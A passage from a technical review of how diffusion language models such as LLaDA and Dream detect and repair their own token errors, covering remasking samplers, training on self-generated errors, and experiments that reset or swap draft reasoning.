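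To prevent this, Kim and Do give each position its own noise level. In their version for tone, the positions to which the classifier is most sensitive get 60% of the normal timestep, so they receive less noise and change less. With 50 steps, this raised the share of texts with the right tone from 83.5% to 85.9%. With 1,000 steps, it made little difference (92.2% against 92.6%), probably because the classifier can repeat a faded adjustment many more times. The method protects any word the classifier favours, so it would also make a wrong word harder to remove if the classifier favoured it.

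## Experiments on errors the model made itself

Most repair tests plant random tokens, but a model's own mistakes usually fit the text around them. *Targeted Remasking* reports a small test of how a wrong word affects the prediction of another word. LLaDA2.1 had to fill the blank in "I went to France and visited the □ Tower", and it gave "Eiffel" a probability of 97%. When "France" was also blanked out, the probability was 82%. Replacing "France" with "banana" lowered it to 33%, though "Eiffel" was still the top prediction. With "Japan", which fits the sentence, the model predicted "Tokyo" at 91%.

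The random word only made the network less certain, while the plausible one led it to a different answer, because "Japan" fits a draft that already contains "Tokyo". This is a single sentence, so it doesn't show how often such errors spread, but it is a reason to doubt that repair rates for random tokens hold for the model's own mistakes.

### D3IM: rebuilding the canvas at every step

In *Revise, Don't Freeze*, Yu and colleagues propose a sampler that freezes nothing, called D3IM. Each step works as follows:

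1. The network reads the draft and predicts a token for every position, including the filled ones.
2. The sampler ranks all positions by the probability of the top prediction.
3. It writes the top predictions into the highest-ranked positions, as many as the schedule allows.
4. It blanks all the others. In the last step there are no others, because every position receives its top prediction.

D3IM keeps a token only if the network predicts it again with enough confidence, so whether D3IM repairs an error depends almost entirely on the network's predictions. If the draft has an 8 where the network gives 6 a probability of 90%, D3IM can replace the 8 with a 6 immediately. If the network is split between 6 and 8, the position probably ranks low in confidence and becomes a blank.

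### How often LLaDA repeats its own wrong tokens

When LLaDA had confidently committed a wrong token, it predicted the same token again 70.1% of the time. Yu and colleagues call this tendency "preservation bias". They attribute it to LLaDA's training drafts, which contain only blanks and correct tokens, so the network never learned that its own predictions might be wrong.

SCOPE trains LLaDA on its own errors. It blanks part of a real text, typically about half, and has the model sample a token for each blank. It keeps the 30% of these tokens with the highest confidence, including any wrong ones, and turns the rest back into blanks. The model then learns to predict the true token both at the remaining blanks and at the positions of the kept tokens. Half of the training steps use ordinary masked training instead, so that the model doesn't get worse at filling blanks. Training takes 500 steps,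 or about 20 minutes on one GPU.

| Prediction at a wrong committed token | Original LLaDA | After SCOPE |
|---|---|---|
| The same wrong token | 70.1% | 17.0% |
| The correct token | 9.2% | 50.2% |
| A third token | 20.7% | 32.8% |

SCOPE improved the choice of replacement as well as the detection of errors. When the network changed a wrong token, the replacement was correct 31% of the time before SCOPE and 60% of the time after. Some of the other replacements may also be good alternatives.

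Many of the errors in SCOPE's training are ones that LLaDA wouldn't normally make. If the model always took its top choice, about 5% of its tokens would be wrong. To get more errors to learn from, Yu and colleagues sampled unlikely tokens more often, which raised the error rate to 20–45%. The extra errors made little difference. A version trained only on top choices scored 66.0% on GSM8K with D3IM, compared with 68.3% for the standard version.

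### Why D3IM makes the untrained model worse

In 64 steps, the original LLaDA solves 55.3% of GSM8K problems with plain sampling and 48.0% with D3IM. D3IM also lowers its scores on the three other benchmarks at every number of steps tested. After SCOPE, D3IM scores higher than plain sampling, at 68.3% compared with 52.8%.

Preservation bias can't explain why the original model scores lower with D3IM than with plain sampling. If the network repeated every token on the canvas, D3IM would behave much like plain sampling. To score lower, D3IM has to replace tokens with worse ones.

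Yu and colleagues switched off parts of D3IM and measured accuracy on 200 GSM8K problems. The original model solved 59.5% with plain sampling and 47.0% with full D3IM. When D3IM could blank a committed token but not overwrite it directly, the score rose to 63.0%, so the direct overwrites were causing the drop. On one problem, D3IM made 274 changes, most of which switched positions back and forth between a line break and a word or digit. After SCOPE, switching off direct overwrites lowered the score from 70.5% to 66.0%, so they had become useful.

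The training losses also suggest that the original network assigns too little probability to its correct tokens. At the start of SCOPE training, the loss at correctly committed tokens was about 0.8, a typical probability of about 45% for the token already there. By the end, the loss was about 0.05, or about 95%. At wrongly committed tokens, the typical probability of the true token rose from 0.2% to 22%. SCOPE therefore trains the network both to keep its correct tokens and to replace its wrong ones, but the wrong-commit test measures only the second effect.

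The original LLaDA also does better with a different sampler. *Finish First, Perfect Later* (Tian et al.) introduced Tolerator, which drafts the text and then refines it without D3IM's ranking of positions. Tolerator raised the original model's GSM8K score from 55.3% to 65.4% with no extra training. Adding SCOPE left that score almost unchanged, at 65.7%, and slightly lowered the scores with two versions of ReMDM. ReMDM always blanks a token before replacing it, so it can't use the direct corrections that SCOPE trains the network to make. A network's repair rate at visible tokens is therefore weak evidence of how well it would do with a sampler that corrects errors in another way.

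Yu and colleagues also tested whether revision limits the spread of early errors. They asked for the answer before the reasoning, which makes the model more likely to commit to an answer too soon. With SCOPE and D3IM, the model solved 68.0% of 200 problems this way and 66.0% with the reasoning first. But the original LLaDA with plain sampling, which can't revise anything, scored about the same in both formats (56.0% and 55.5%). Putting the answer first evidently didn't lower accuracy even without revision, so the test provides little evidence about whether revision stops errors from spreading.

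### Does the source of the training errors matter?

LLaDA's original training included no wrong visible tokens, whether from the model itself or from another source, and didn't score predictions at visible positions. Any of these gaps could explain why LLaDA corrects itself so poorly.

Extra training alone did not help. When Yu and colleagues gave LLaDA another 500 steps of ordinary masked training on the same data, it scored 46.2% with D3IM, slightly below the model without those steps. XDLM, a version of LLaDA trained on a mixture of blanks and random tokens, scored 60.3% without any training on the model's own errors. This is about 60% of the improvement from 48.0% to 68.3% seen with SCOPE, but the estimate is rough because XDLM's training differs from SCOPE in other ways too.

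Two other studies compare random errors with the model's own more directly. In *Learn from Your Mistakes*, Schiff, Belhasin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned LLaDA with ProSeCo, a method in which the model fills every blank in a partly masked text with its top prediction, then learns to recover the true text from the result. During generation, the sampler alternates between filling blanks and running correction loops. In each loop, the network fills all the remaining blanks and revises the full text one or more times. The sampler then copies the revised tokens into the positions that were filled before the loop began. For comparison, they also fine-tuned LLaDA on the same data with blanks only, and with a mixture of blanks and random tokens.

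In *BackPlay*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) left the fine-tuned model unchanged and trained a small add-on network to score how likely each visible token is to be correct. The sampler remasks the lowest-scoring tokens. To create training examples, they took the model's predictions from a draft with many blanks and inserted them into a version of the same text with fewer blanks, so that the add-on could learn to spot early mistakes using later context. In a control, they replaced the model's predictions with random tokens and kept everything else the same.

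| Study and test | No training on wrong tokens | Random errors | Own errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, GSM8K | 46.2% | 60.3% | 68.3% |
| Schiff and colleagues, GSM8K | 88.9% | 89.0% | 92.2% |
| Schiff and colleagues, MATH | 46.6% | 48.5% | 55.1% |
| Liu and colleagues, GSM8K, five tokens per pass | 47.7% | 49.4% | 59.5% |
| Liu and colleagues, MBPP, four tokens per pass | 24.6% | 29.8% | 33.8% |

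MATH is a set of competition math problems, and MBPP is a set of short programming problems. Training on the model's own errors gives the best score in every row, but the effect of training on random errors varies a lot.

The *BackPlay* control is the cleanest evidence that the source of the training errors matters, because it changes only that source. On GSM8K, the add-on trained on random errors did worse than remasking tokens at random, which scored 51.1%, probably because it flagged very few tokens. Remasked tokens need refilling, so more remasking usually means more passes. At one token per pass, the model used about 160 passes per answer without correction, 158 with this add-on and 246 with the one trained on the model's own errors. Learning to spot random tokens seems to have prepared the add-on poorly for spotting real mistakes, though the pass counts don't prove this because they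 also depend on answer length.

Training on the model's own errors helps most when the model makes many of them. It raised GSM8K accuracy over no correction by 11.8 points when the model generated five tokens per pass, but by only 1.3 points at one token per pass. As in PURL's training, though, the text around each inserted mistake is correct.

Schiff and colleagues ran two further controls. A model given twice as many ordinary training steps still performed worse than ProSeCo, and the correction loop didn't fix the errors of a model that had only ordinary training. The second result agrees with the finding that D3IM needs matching training.

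Some of ProSeCo's benefit comes from generating better text rather than correcting errors. On GSM8K, the model scored 91.4% with the correction loop switched off, so three quarters of its gain over ordinary fine-tuning didn't depend on correction. On MBPP, nearly all of the gain did depend on correction. ProSeCo scored 57.4% without it and 69.3% with it, while ordinary fine-tuning scored 56.9%. Schiff and colleagues suggest that training on flawed drafts makes the network more robust to errors in its context, even when it doesn't correct them.

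Yao's training of LLaDA2.1 on its own errors is weaker evidence on this question because it has no comparison with random errors on the same data, but the individual cases are still informative. When asked how many tons of coal a factory saves in 30 days at 39 tons a day, the original model correctly worked out 1170 but then answered 11770. The retrained model answered 1170. On a trivia question about a dog breed, the original model wrote 7,819 tokens, made 59 edits and never gave a usable answer, while the retrained model answered "labrador" in 49 tokens with no edits. The retrained model still got digits wrong in its final answers to 52 of 1,097 CMATH problems.

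### Blanking a suspect token instead of replacing it

*Targeted Remasking* and *Remask, Don't Replace*, both also by Yao, describe the same method, token-to-mask refinement. It makes LLaDA2.1's sampler remask doubtful tokens instead of overwriting them.

Waiting to replace a token can prevent a bad edit. In one example, the correct answer was 857, and the model had committed only the 8. The standard editor replaced the 8 with a 6. Under the new rule, the sampler blanked the 8 instead, and the network predicted it again with 94% probability once the 5 and the 7 were in place.

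*Targeted Remasking* analyzes the 194 CMATH problems that LLaDA2.1 got wrong with its standard editor. In 155 of them, the reasoning reached the correct number but the final answer was different. The most common faults were extra digits (44 cases, such as 188 for 18), missing digits (26), a repeated answer marker (25) and a single wrong digit (14). In the other 39, the reasoning itself contained mistakes.

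Remasking repaired 92 of the 155 corrupted answers (59.4%), but 28 new ones appeared, leaving 91. *Remask, Don't Replace* reports the net reduction from the same data, which is 64 answers, or 41.3%.

Errors in the reasoning fell only from 39 to 38. This is probably because the steps after a reasoning mistake are usually consistent with it, whereas a corrupted final answer contradicts a correct number earlier in the text, much as an error planted in a finished text does.

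The benefit of remasking depends heavily on how the model is run. In these tests, remasking raised accuracy on CMATH from 82.3% to 88.3%. A revised version of *Remask, Don't Replace* uses different decoding software and remasks more readily. It reports 92.26% with the standard editor and 92.35% with remasking, a difference of one problem. Only 85 answers are wrong with the standard editor, so the number of corrupted answers must have fallen by at least 70 without any remasking. The 59.4% therefore applies to errors that were common in one set-up and may be rare in others. Yao's training study starts from the same 82.3%, so its gain on CMATH might also shrink in a different set-up.

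Remasking lowered the score on a set of 164 programming problems by 3 points in *Targeted Remasking* but raised it by 3.7 points in the revised tests.

Remasking could help by hiding the doubtful token from the network or by waiting for more context, and the revised tests also separate these two effects. All three versions below use the same rule to identify doubtful tokens.

| What happens to a doubtful token | GSM8K accuracy |
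|---|---|
| The sampler replaces it immediately | 89.39% |
| The sampler blanks it and refills it in the same step | 89.99% |
| The sampler blanks it and refills it in a later step | 91.13% |

The order of the rows suggests that both help, but neither difference between neighbouring rows is statistically significant. Limiting each position to one remasking cut the method's GSM8K gain over the standard editor from about 1.6 points to 0.23. Some positions may need to be remasked again after the text around them has settled.

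Only 8.5% of the immediate refills changed the token, and when the sampler remasked every token with a probability below 90%, only 1.2% of the remasked positions received a different one. Most of the remasked tokens were probably correct to begin with, so these percentages don't measure how often the sampler repairs errors. On GSM8K, remasking fixed 56 answers that the standard editor got wrong and spoiled 35 that it got right.

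Remasking used 2.2 times as many passes on GSM8K, but extra passes alone don't explain the gains. Making the standard editor fill blanks more cautiously gave it more passes too, yet it still scored below the best remasking results on all five benchmarks tested.

Remasking also seems to need a network with some training in correction. On the base version of LLaDA, which has none, remasking raised GSM8K accuracy by only 0.08 points.

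## Experiments that reopen a known wrong token

A remasking sampler can leave an error in place because it never blanks the wrong token, or because the network fills the blank with the same token again. Experimenters can remove detection from the test by using the known answer to choose which tokens to blank. Any remaining error is then one the network failed to replace.

### One wrong digit in a Sudoku

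Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate*, ran this test on Sudoku. They fine-tuned LLaDA on worked solutions to four-by-four puzzles, which use the digits 1 to 4, and gave it 190 puzzles. Each puzzle had a unique solution, so every cell had only one correct digit. The model wrote its reasoning and the finished grid on a canvas of 128 tokens over 128 steps.

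They then blanked one wrong cell, left the rest of the draft unchanged and had the network predict the cell again. The network gave the old wrong digit an average probability of 86.9%. When they blanked the cell sixteen steps after the model had committed it, the average was 96.2%. The correct digit rarely ranked above the wrong one.

The 86.9% mostly reflects how confident the model already was in its mistakes. The model commits about one token per step, so blanking a cell right after it is filled gives the model nearly the same draft from which it chose the digit. Sixteen steps later, the draft also contains text generated while the wrong digit was in place. The rise to 96.2% suggests that this text supports the error, but the two averages cover different sets of observations, so they don't track how individual errors develop.

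A model can apply the rules of Sudoku perfectly and still restore a wrong digit. Suppose a row should read 1 2 3 4 and the model has written 1 2 4 3. If the experimenter blanks only the 4, the row reads 1 2 □ 3, and 4 is the only digit that fits the row.

Correct tokens come back in much the same way. In *Commitment Before Realization*, Zhou, Wang and Van de Cruys (2026) blanked a required word at the halfway point of 100 runs in which LLaDA had used it. The word returned to the same position in 71% to 73% of runs. In both tests, the network tended to restore the token the draft had been built around, whether it was right or wrong.

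Masking one token is therefore a fair way to test what its context implies, because everything else stays the same and the network can't copy the old token, as it often does when a wrong token stays visible. But masking one token doesn't show much about whether the whole draft can recover. Restoring the 3 in the Sudoku row would leave the second wrong digit in place, so the row would read 1 2 3 3.

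A draft can also recover without the wrong word being corrected. In another version of the experiment, Zhou and colleagues replaced the required word with a wrong one that the sampler couldn't change. The required word still appeared elsewhere in 92% to 96% of the finished texts, typically about five words away. Some of those texts would have contained it twice anyway, but the share was still 88% to 94% for prompts where the original output used the word only once.

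### Reopening every wrong cell

Oh and colleagues also tried larger repairs. The model left 84 of the 190 puzzles unsolved even with a sampler that could remask its own tokens, and 77 of these had wrong cells suitable for the test.

| Part of the draft reopened | Puzzles repaired, out of 77 |
|---|---|
| Every wrong cell | 6 |
| Every wrong cell and some of the reasoning, with the best single setting for all puzzles | 13 |
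| Every wrong cell and some of the reasoning, with the best setting for each puzzle | 15 |

The smallest setting reopens the reasoning the model wrote from its earliest wrong cell onward, and the largest starts 64 steps earlier. Choosing the best setting for each puzzle requires knowing the correct answer, so 15 is an upper limit for this method.

Blanking every wrong cell avoids the problem with swapped digits. The visible cells are all correct and, together with the clues, allow only the right solution. Yet 71 of the 77 puzzles stayed unsolved. The remaining reasoning is a likely cause, because the network can take a wrong digit from it. But at least 62 puzzles stayed unsolved even when some of the reasoning was blank too, and some of them may have been too hard for the model. An experimenter could tell these explanations apart by restarting the same puzzles from a blank canvas with some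 randomness and counting how many the model solves.

### Detecting an error and replacing it

The network's hidden states, the vectors it computes at each position before predicting, contain information about which cells are wrong. Oh and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on these vectors to separate wrong cells from correct ones. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong cell gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

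On finished grids, the probe scored 0.838, compared with 0.685 for a score based on the model's confidence. When the model first filled a cell, the probe scored 0.866 and confidence scored 0.732. A detector could get part of this score by recognizing hard puzzles, so another test compared cells within the same puzzle. In that test, a separate detector trained on hidden states scored 0.817, while confidence scored 0.489, no better than chance.

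So a probe can often identify a wrong cell even though the network would fill it with the same digit again. The probe only has to judge whether the digit is wrong, and it was trained using correct answers that the model doesn't have when it writes. To repair the cell, the network must also give the correct digit a higher probability than the old one.

Hidden states don't always reveal more than confidence does. In *A Heckler in the Hidden State*, Miglani, Chadha and colleagues (2026) trained probes on six diffusion models to predict whether a whole program would pass its tests. On one of them, DiffuCoder, the probe scored 0.842, while two measures of the model's own confidence scored 0.838 and 0.798. This comparison covers only 95 programs for 19 problems.

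Miglani and colleagues also tried to use the signal to improve the code. While DiffuCoder generated code, they shifted its hidden states in the direction that the probe associated with passing programs. The model solved 14 of 30 tasks with this shift, 15 without it, and 5 with a shift in the opposite direction. They suggest that a general signal of correctness is too coarse for repair, since one program may need a different loop condition and another may need an extra line.

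### Rewriting a whole block

DiVR, a method from Oh and colleagues, can revise a draft without locating the wrong token. They trained a verifier on the model's own solutions to predict from a partial draft whether the final answer will be right. The model writes in blocks of 32 tokens, and the verifier scores the draft after each one. If the score is below 0.5, the sampler blanks the whole block, writes four alternatives with some randomness, and keeps the original unless an alternative scores higher. It can do this up to three times per problem.

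DiVR raised the GSM8K accuracy of a copy of LLaDA fine-tuned on that benchmark from 68.7% to 78.8%, using 2.1 times as much computation. It corrected 154 wrong answers and made 20 right ones wrong. The table shows which block the sampler rewrote first in the runs that DiVR corrected. In a Countdown problem, the model must reach a target by doing arithmetic with three given numbers.

| Benchmark | Wrong answers corrected | Repair began in first block | In second block | Later |
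|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 154 of 413 | 114 | 28 | 12 |
| MATH-500 | 52 of 377 | 25 | 15 | 12 |
| Countdown | 59 of 322 | 58 | 1 | 0 |

A repair that begins in the first block is a restart, because only the prompt remains. Oh and colleagues say the pattern arises because the first block fixes how the model interprets the problem and later text tends to follow it. On Countdown, the model writes its whole sum in the first block. The order of the checks probably contributes too, since the verifier may reject a bad first block before the model can make a mistake in the second.

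Rewriting a later block can reproduce the error. In one problem, a shopper with $140 spends $60 on jeans and $20 on a bag. The model's second block added all three amounts and got $220. Two of the four alternatives made the same mistake in the same words. The other two added up the spending first, which led to the correct answer of $60.

Much of DiVR's gain comes from choosing well among the alternatives. When Oh and colleagues generated four complete answers per problem, one picked at random was right 68.7% of the time, the same as without DiVR. When they kept the block-rewriting procedure but replaced the verifier with the model's confidence, accuracy was 72.2%. Using the verifier to pick the best of the four complete answers gave 82.2%, but took about four times the original computation. Rewriting blocks therefore takes less computation than generating several complete answers, but it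 doesn't correct more answers.

In a smaller test of a single rewrite, Oh and colleagues saved 436 partial drafts and continued each one twice, once unchanged and once after rewriting the latest block. Among the 115 drafts that the verifier scored below 0.1, rewriting raised the share that ended correctly from 13.9% to 26.1%. It rescued 16 of the 99 drafts that failed when continued unchanged, or 16%. In the Sudoku test, the best single setting rescued 17%. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but rewriting one block doesn't seem much more reliable for saving a bad draft.

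### Reopening an answer that settled too early

Zhao, Yu and Zhao (2026) studied wrong answers that settle early in *LOCKR*. They had DiffusionGemma and LLaDA2.0-mini write the answer before the reasoning, and looked for runs in which the answer stayed the same from about a quarter of the way through to the halfway point. A wrong answer settled this way in 15% to 36% of DiffusionGemma's runs, depending on the problem set, and in about 60% of LLaDA2.0-mini's.

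One experiment tested whether hidden states add information by pairing wrong early answers with correct ones that looked similar on 18 measures, including confidence. A detector that read the hidden states over several steps had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.84, while confidence alone was at chance. The matching makes confidence nearly useless by design, so this result doesn't show how well confidence identifies wrong answers in ordinary runs.

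For each answer it flags as risky, LOCKR creates eight new continuations. Each starts from a draft saved between 10% and 80% of the way through the run, blanks some text around the answer and resumes with random sampling. In the matched test, half of the answers were wrong at the halfway point. At least one of the eight continuations reached the right answer in only 25% to 46% of these cases. Keeping the answers that were already correct and picking a correct continuation whenever one existed would therefore have raised accuracy from 50% to between 62% and 73%.

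Some of these answers might have changed by the end without remasking, which would make the method look better than it is. But DiffusionGemma was a difficult model for this test because it learned from random tokens, so blanks may have been unfamiliar input.

LOCKR chooses imperfectly and reached 52% to 68% on the matched test. In one case, seven of the eight continuations agreed on a wrong answer, but LOCKR picked the correct one. On the original, unmatched problem sets, it raised accuracy by 2.2 to 5.4 percentage points.

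### Does it matter which token is reopened?

In the Sudoku test, reopening exactly the right cells rarely helped. But Zhou and colleagues found that reopening almost any of several candidate tokens helped when LLaDA had failed to follow an instruction, such as to use certain words or keep to a length. For 396 prompts with failed runs, they returned to an unfinished draft, blanked one or three committed tokens and let the model continue. They used classifier-free guidance, which strengthens the prompt's influence by comparing the model's predictions with and without it.

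Blanking three tokens early in the run raised the success rate from 36.9% to 54.5% for drafts that had at some stage been on course to succeed, and from 9.1% to 24.3% for drafts that never had been.

Zhou and colleagues compared five ways of choosing which tokens to reopen. The method that required the most computation ran many trial continuations to estimate how each token affected the chance of success, and the one that required the least used the model's confidence in each token when it committed it. When each method chose a single token, these two picked the same one only 14% to 36% of the time, yet they recovered about the same number of runs. Zhou and colleagues conclude that reopening some position matters more than which position is reopened.

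The results may differ from Sudoku's partly because these instructions leave more freedom. A required word can go in many places, whereas each Sudoku cell accepts only one digit. The test also doesn't show that every position works equally well, because none of the five methods chose tokens at random.

*Remask, Don't Replace* tests random remasking with LLaDA2.1 on GSM8K. The model scored 86.6% without correction and 91.3% with the heaviest random remasking, about the same as with targeted remasking (91.1%). Random remasking needed about five times as many passes, so choosing the tokens carefully mainly saved computation in this case.

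Zhou and colleagues also found and fixed an error in their own measurements. Their sampler used a preset number of blanks to fill at each step, which didn't include the ones it had reopened. A draft with three reopened tokens therefore ended with three blanks, which the software silently deleted, leaving gaps in the text. After they fixed this and reran the test, the success rates with reopening changed by only 1.5 percentage points on average, but the fluency result reversed. The texts with reopened tokens read at least as smoothly as the controls, with a perplexity of 183 against the controls' 264 in one comparison.

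A similar fault may explain the large losses in Lu's deletion test.

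## Experiments that erase or swap the model's draft reasoning

When a sampler reopens a wrong Sudoku cell, the reasoning still on the canvas may lead it to fill in the same digit again. In *The Answer Is Not the State*, Liao and Li (2026) tested this kind of influence directly by giving a model new evidence partway through a run, then either erasing its reasoning or replacing it with reasoning from another run. They call a run corrigible if the evidence now on the canvas can still change the answer after the model has committed part of its text. They call this corrigibility "trajectory-level" because it depends on what the model has already written as well as on whether the answer is blank.

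### Why evidence might arrive late

Search results may reach a model while its draft is half finished. *Continuous Interaction Diffusion* (Cao, 2026) proposes a design in which results enter the draft as they arrive and reopen the parts they contradict. The paper reports no experiments, but *Self-Augmenting Retrieval for Diffusion Language Models* (Jünger, Lovelace and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system, SARDI. At each step, SARDI searches again using the question and the current draft, including the network's tentative predictions, so the evidence changes during the run.

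Suppose the question is which city has the museum that displays the Mona Lisa. The first search finds a passage naming the Louvre, and the model drafts "□ is home to the Louvre, which displays the Mona Lisa". A second search, using that draft, finds a passage placing the Louvre in Paris, and the model fills the blank with "Paris".

SARDI never changes a committed token. The new passage helps because the answer is still blank when it arrives, since SARDI leaves most tokens blank until the network gives them a probability of at least 90%. On one set of such questions, accuracy rose from 43.7% with a single search to 57.8%. Evidence is less likely to help if it arrives after the model has written both an answer and an argument for it.

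### One question, two resets

Liao and Li used HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from more than one Wikipedia passage. They gave each question four answer options, A to D. The prompt presents one wrong option as the user's belief and instructs the model to check it. The canvas has 160 positions for evidence, 64 for reasoning and one for the answer letter.

On one question, the right option was B and the user's suggestion was C. Dream's run went like this:

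1. Until step 20 of 32, the evidence positions are blank, and Dream works on its reasoning and answer without them.
2. At step 20, the experimenter writes the relevant Wikipedia sentences into the evidence positions, where they stay.
3. At step 24, the answer on the canvas is C. The experimenter applies either an answer reset, which blanks only the letter, or a path reset, which blanks the letter and all the reasoning.
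4. The sampler fills any blanks in the reasoning first and the answer last.

Dream chose C again after the answer reset, even though the canvas now contained the evidence for B, but it chose B after the path reset.

Liao and Li ran each question with three versions of the evidence. The correct version is the original Wikipedia text, and the corrupt version is the same text with the right answer replaced by the wrong option from the prompt. The absent version is a message that no verified passage is available. It serves as a control because a path reset makes the model rewrite more text, which could raise accuracy even without evidence.

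### How the resets changed the answers

The main test ran Dream, LLaDA and iLLaDA (a newer model from the LLaDA family) on 150 questions. Each cell gives the share of answers that were right, then the share that matched the wrong suggestion.

| Reset at step 24 | Correct evidence | Corrupt evidence | Absent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3% / 40.0% | 41.3% / 40.0% | 41.3% / 40.0% |
| Answer only | 55.6% / 35.1% | 37.1% / 51.1% | 42.0% / 41.3% |
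| Reasoning and answer | 96.7% / 2.4% | 8.7% / 90.0% | 33.6% / 35.6% |

Without a reset, the evidence made no difference, because the models had committed every answer before step 20. The one-letter answer slot probably contributes to this early commitment. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Answer First, Reason Later*, found that LLaDA typically committed such a slot 2% of the way through a run and Dream 0.7% of the way through. When the models answered competition maths problems without a reserved slot, they typically committed the answer 23% and 42% of the way through, respectively. The predicted answer can also stop changing before the sampler commits it. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Two Clocks in Diffusion MLLMs*, found that the predicted answer of LaViDa, a diffusion model that also reads images, stopped changing while 89% to 98% of the reasoning positions were still blank.

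The path reset beats the answer reset by 41.1 points when the evidence is correct but does 8.4 points worse when the evidence is absent, so rewriting alone doesn't help. Liao and Li subtract the second difference from the first to get their main result, an effect of 49.6 points (the table's rounded figures give 49.5), which therefore combines the gain with evidence and the loss without it. The effect is large in all three models, at 41.3 points for Dream, 51.3 for LLaDA and 56.0 for iLLaDA.

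With corrupt evidence, the result reverses. After a path reset, 90% of the answers match the false passage. So the path reset makes the models follow whatever evidence is on the canvas, without making them better at recognizing errors.

Liao and Li also counted how often the old letter came back, whether it was right or wrong. With correct evidence, it returned in 323 of 450 runs after an answer reset and in 195 after a path reset. Of the 450 old letters, 186 were right and 264 were wrong, so at least 137 of the wrong ones (52%) returned after an answer reset. After a path reset, only 15 final answers were wrong, so at most 15 of the wrong letters (6%) returned.

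In these runs, the sampler always took the most likely token. The effect is much smaller when it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. On a separate set of 50 questions, the same calculation gives 60 points for Dream and LLaDA with the first method and 13.8 points with the second. Liao and Li present the second figure as evidence that the effect persists, and it does, but it is less than a quarter as large.

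The path reset also changes the order of writing, since the new answer comes after the new reasoning. Yeom and colleagues tested the effect of order separately by keeping the answer slot blank until about halfway through a run. Accuracy was 2.5 points higher in LLaDA and 13.9 points higher in Dream than when they held back a reasoning token for the same time. Order could therefore explain part of the path reset's advantage, but it can't easily explain all of it, because the same change of order came with lower accuracy when evidence was absent.

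### Why early and late evidence gave identical results

In another test, Dream and LLaDA each solved 50 arithmetic problems, each a chain of eight operations. The runs were paired: the evidence, an intermediate result, arrived at step 2 in one run and at step 20 in the other. With three versions of the evidence, there were 300 pairs across the two models. After a path reset at step 24, both runs in every pair ended with the same answer and the same reasoning, word for word.

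The two runs agree because a path reset removes everything the model has written and leaves both with the same canvas. Later steps receive only that canvas, so without random sampling the runs must finish identically. A mismatch would have meant a software fault, such as a token the reset had missed. The 300 matches are therefore a check on the experiment and provide no evidence about how well the models revise.

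In the answer-reset experiment, the early and late runs disagreed in 26.7% of pairs. Both runs had the same evidence on the canvas when the model chose its final answer, and only the reasoning left there could differ.

Erasing the reasoning can also remove useful work. When correct evidence arrived early, Dream got 64% of the arithmetic problems right after an answer reset and 38% after a path reset. The new reasoning may have been worse because the model had only eight steps left to fill 96 positions. When the evidence arrived late, the old reasoning was less useful, and the path reset raised accuracy from 26% to 38%.

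### Dream's exception on free-form answers

Liao and Li then tested the model on 100 new questions, removing the answer options and the user's suggestion and giving it 16 positions for a short answer. An answer counted as right only if it matched the reference, apart from small differences in formatting. They also tried a full restart from a blank canvas, with the evidence in the prompt. The table gives the share of right answers with correct evidence.

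| Model | Answer reset | Path reset | Full restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream | 65% | 66% | 64% |
| LLaDA | 8% | 54% | 57% |
| iLLaDA | 4% | 67% | 70% |

The path reset performs about as well as a full restart in all three models, which makes sense because it keeps nothing the model wrote. It beats the answer reset by 46 points in LLaDA, 63 in iLLaDA and only 1 in Dream. LLaDA and iLLaDA can evidently use the evidence when they start over, but they rarely do while their old reasoning is on the canvas.

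Blanking the answer was enough for Dream to use the new evidence, so its result isn't a failure to revise. Nobody has tested why blanking the answer was enough. Dream may have written little reasoning that could support an old answer. When Jünger and colleagues gave an unmodified Dream retrieved passages for 500 questions, it produced a right answer with step-by-step reasoning 1% of the time and a right answer without it 27%. But this wouldn't explain why Dream's old reasoning had such a strong effect in the multiple-choice test. The prompt in that test suggested a wrong option, which may have led Dream to write reasoning that supported it.

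The old answers in LLaDA and iLLaDA may not have been factual errors either. Until step 20, the evidence positions in this test contained a message that no passage was available. When that message was never replaced, none of the three models gave any right answers after either reset. The models probably wrote that they couldn't tell, and the leftover reasoning may then have preserved that reply after the evidence replaced the message.

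### Swapping the reasoning between runs

Liao and Li moved reasoning from one run to another to test whether its content matters. *Thought Branches* describes an earlier experiment of this kind, from 2025, that measures how the opening sentences of reasoning written under a misleading hint affect an autoregressive model's final answer. With a diffusion canvas, the experimenter can swap all the reasoning at once and leave everything around it unchanged.

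In this test, the model received its evidence, either a correct or a corrupt passage, at step 2. At step 24, the experimenter replaced the reasoning in one run with the tokens from another run on the same question, blanked the answer and let the sampler fill it in. In one condition, the two runs had opposite evidence, so reasoning written with the corrupt passage went into a run with the correct one, or the reverse. The table gives the share of right answers across the three models.

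| Reasoning on the canvas | Run with correct evidence | Run with corrupt evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The run's own | 70.4% | 29.1% |
| From a run with the opposite evidence | 54.0% | 48.2% |
| The same opposite reasoning, shuffled | 86.2% | 23.8% |
| From a run with absent evidence | 61.8% | 35.1% |
| Blank | 96.9% | 9.1% |

Swapping in reasoning from another run shifts the model's answer towards that run's answer. Accuracy falls by 16.4 points when the evidence is correct and rises by 19.1 points when it is corrupt, an average shift of 17.8 points.

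Shuffling puts the same tokens in a random order. Coherent opposite reasoning moves the answer 28.3 points further than the shuffled version, so the presence of certain words doesn't fully explain the effect. But shuffling also makes the text ungrammatical, as Liao and Li acknowledge, and nonsensical text may have little effect on the network. When given correct evidence, the models did better with shuffled reasoning (86.2%) than with their own (70.4%).

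Reasoning from runs without the evidence is a more fluent comparison. Opposite reasoning moves the answer about 10 points further than this reasoning does. That difference may better reflect the effect of what the reasoning argues for, although reasoning written without the evidence often supports a wrong option too.

The models' own reasoning also lowered accuracy by 26.5 points compared with blanks, even when correct evidence was on the canvas from step 2. A likely cause is that the models had often chosen an answer before the evidence arrived and then wrote reasoning to fit it. In the arithmetic test, LLaDA had committed its answer by step 2 in 78% of runs.

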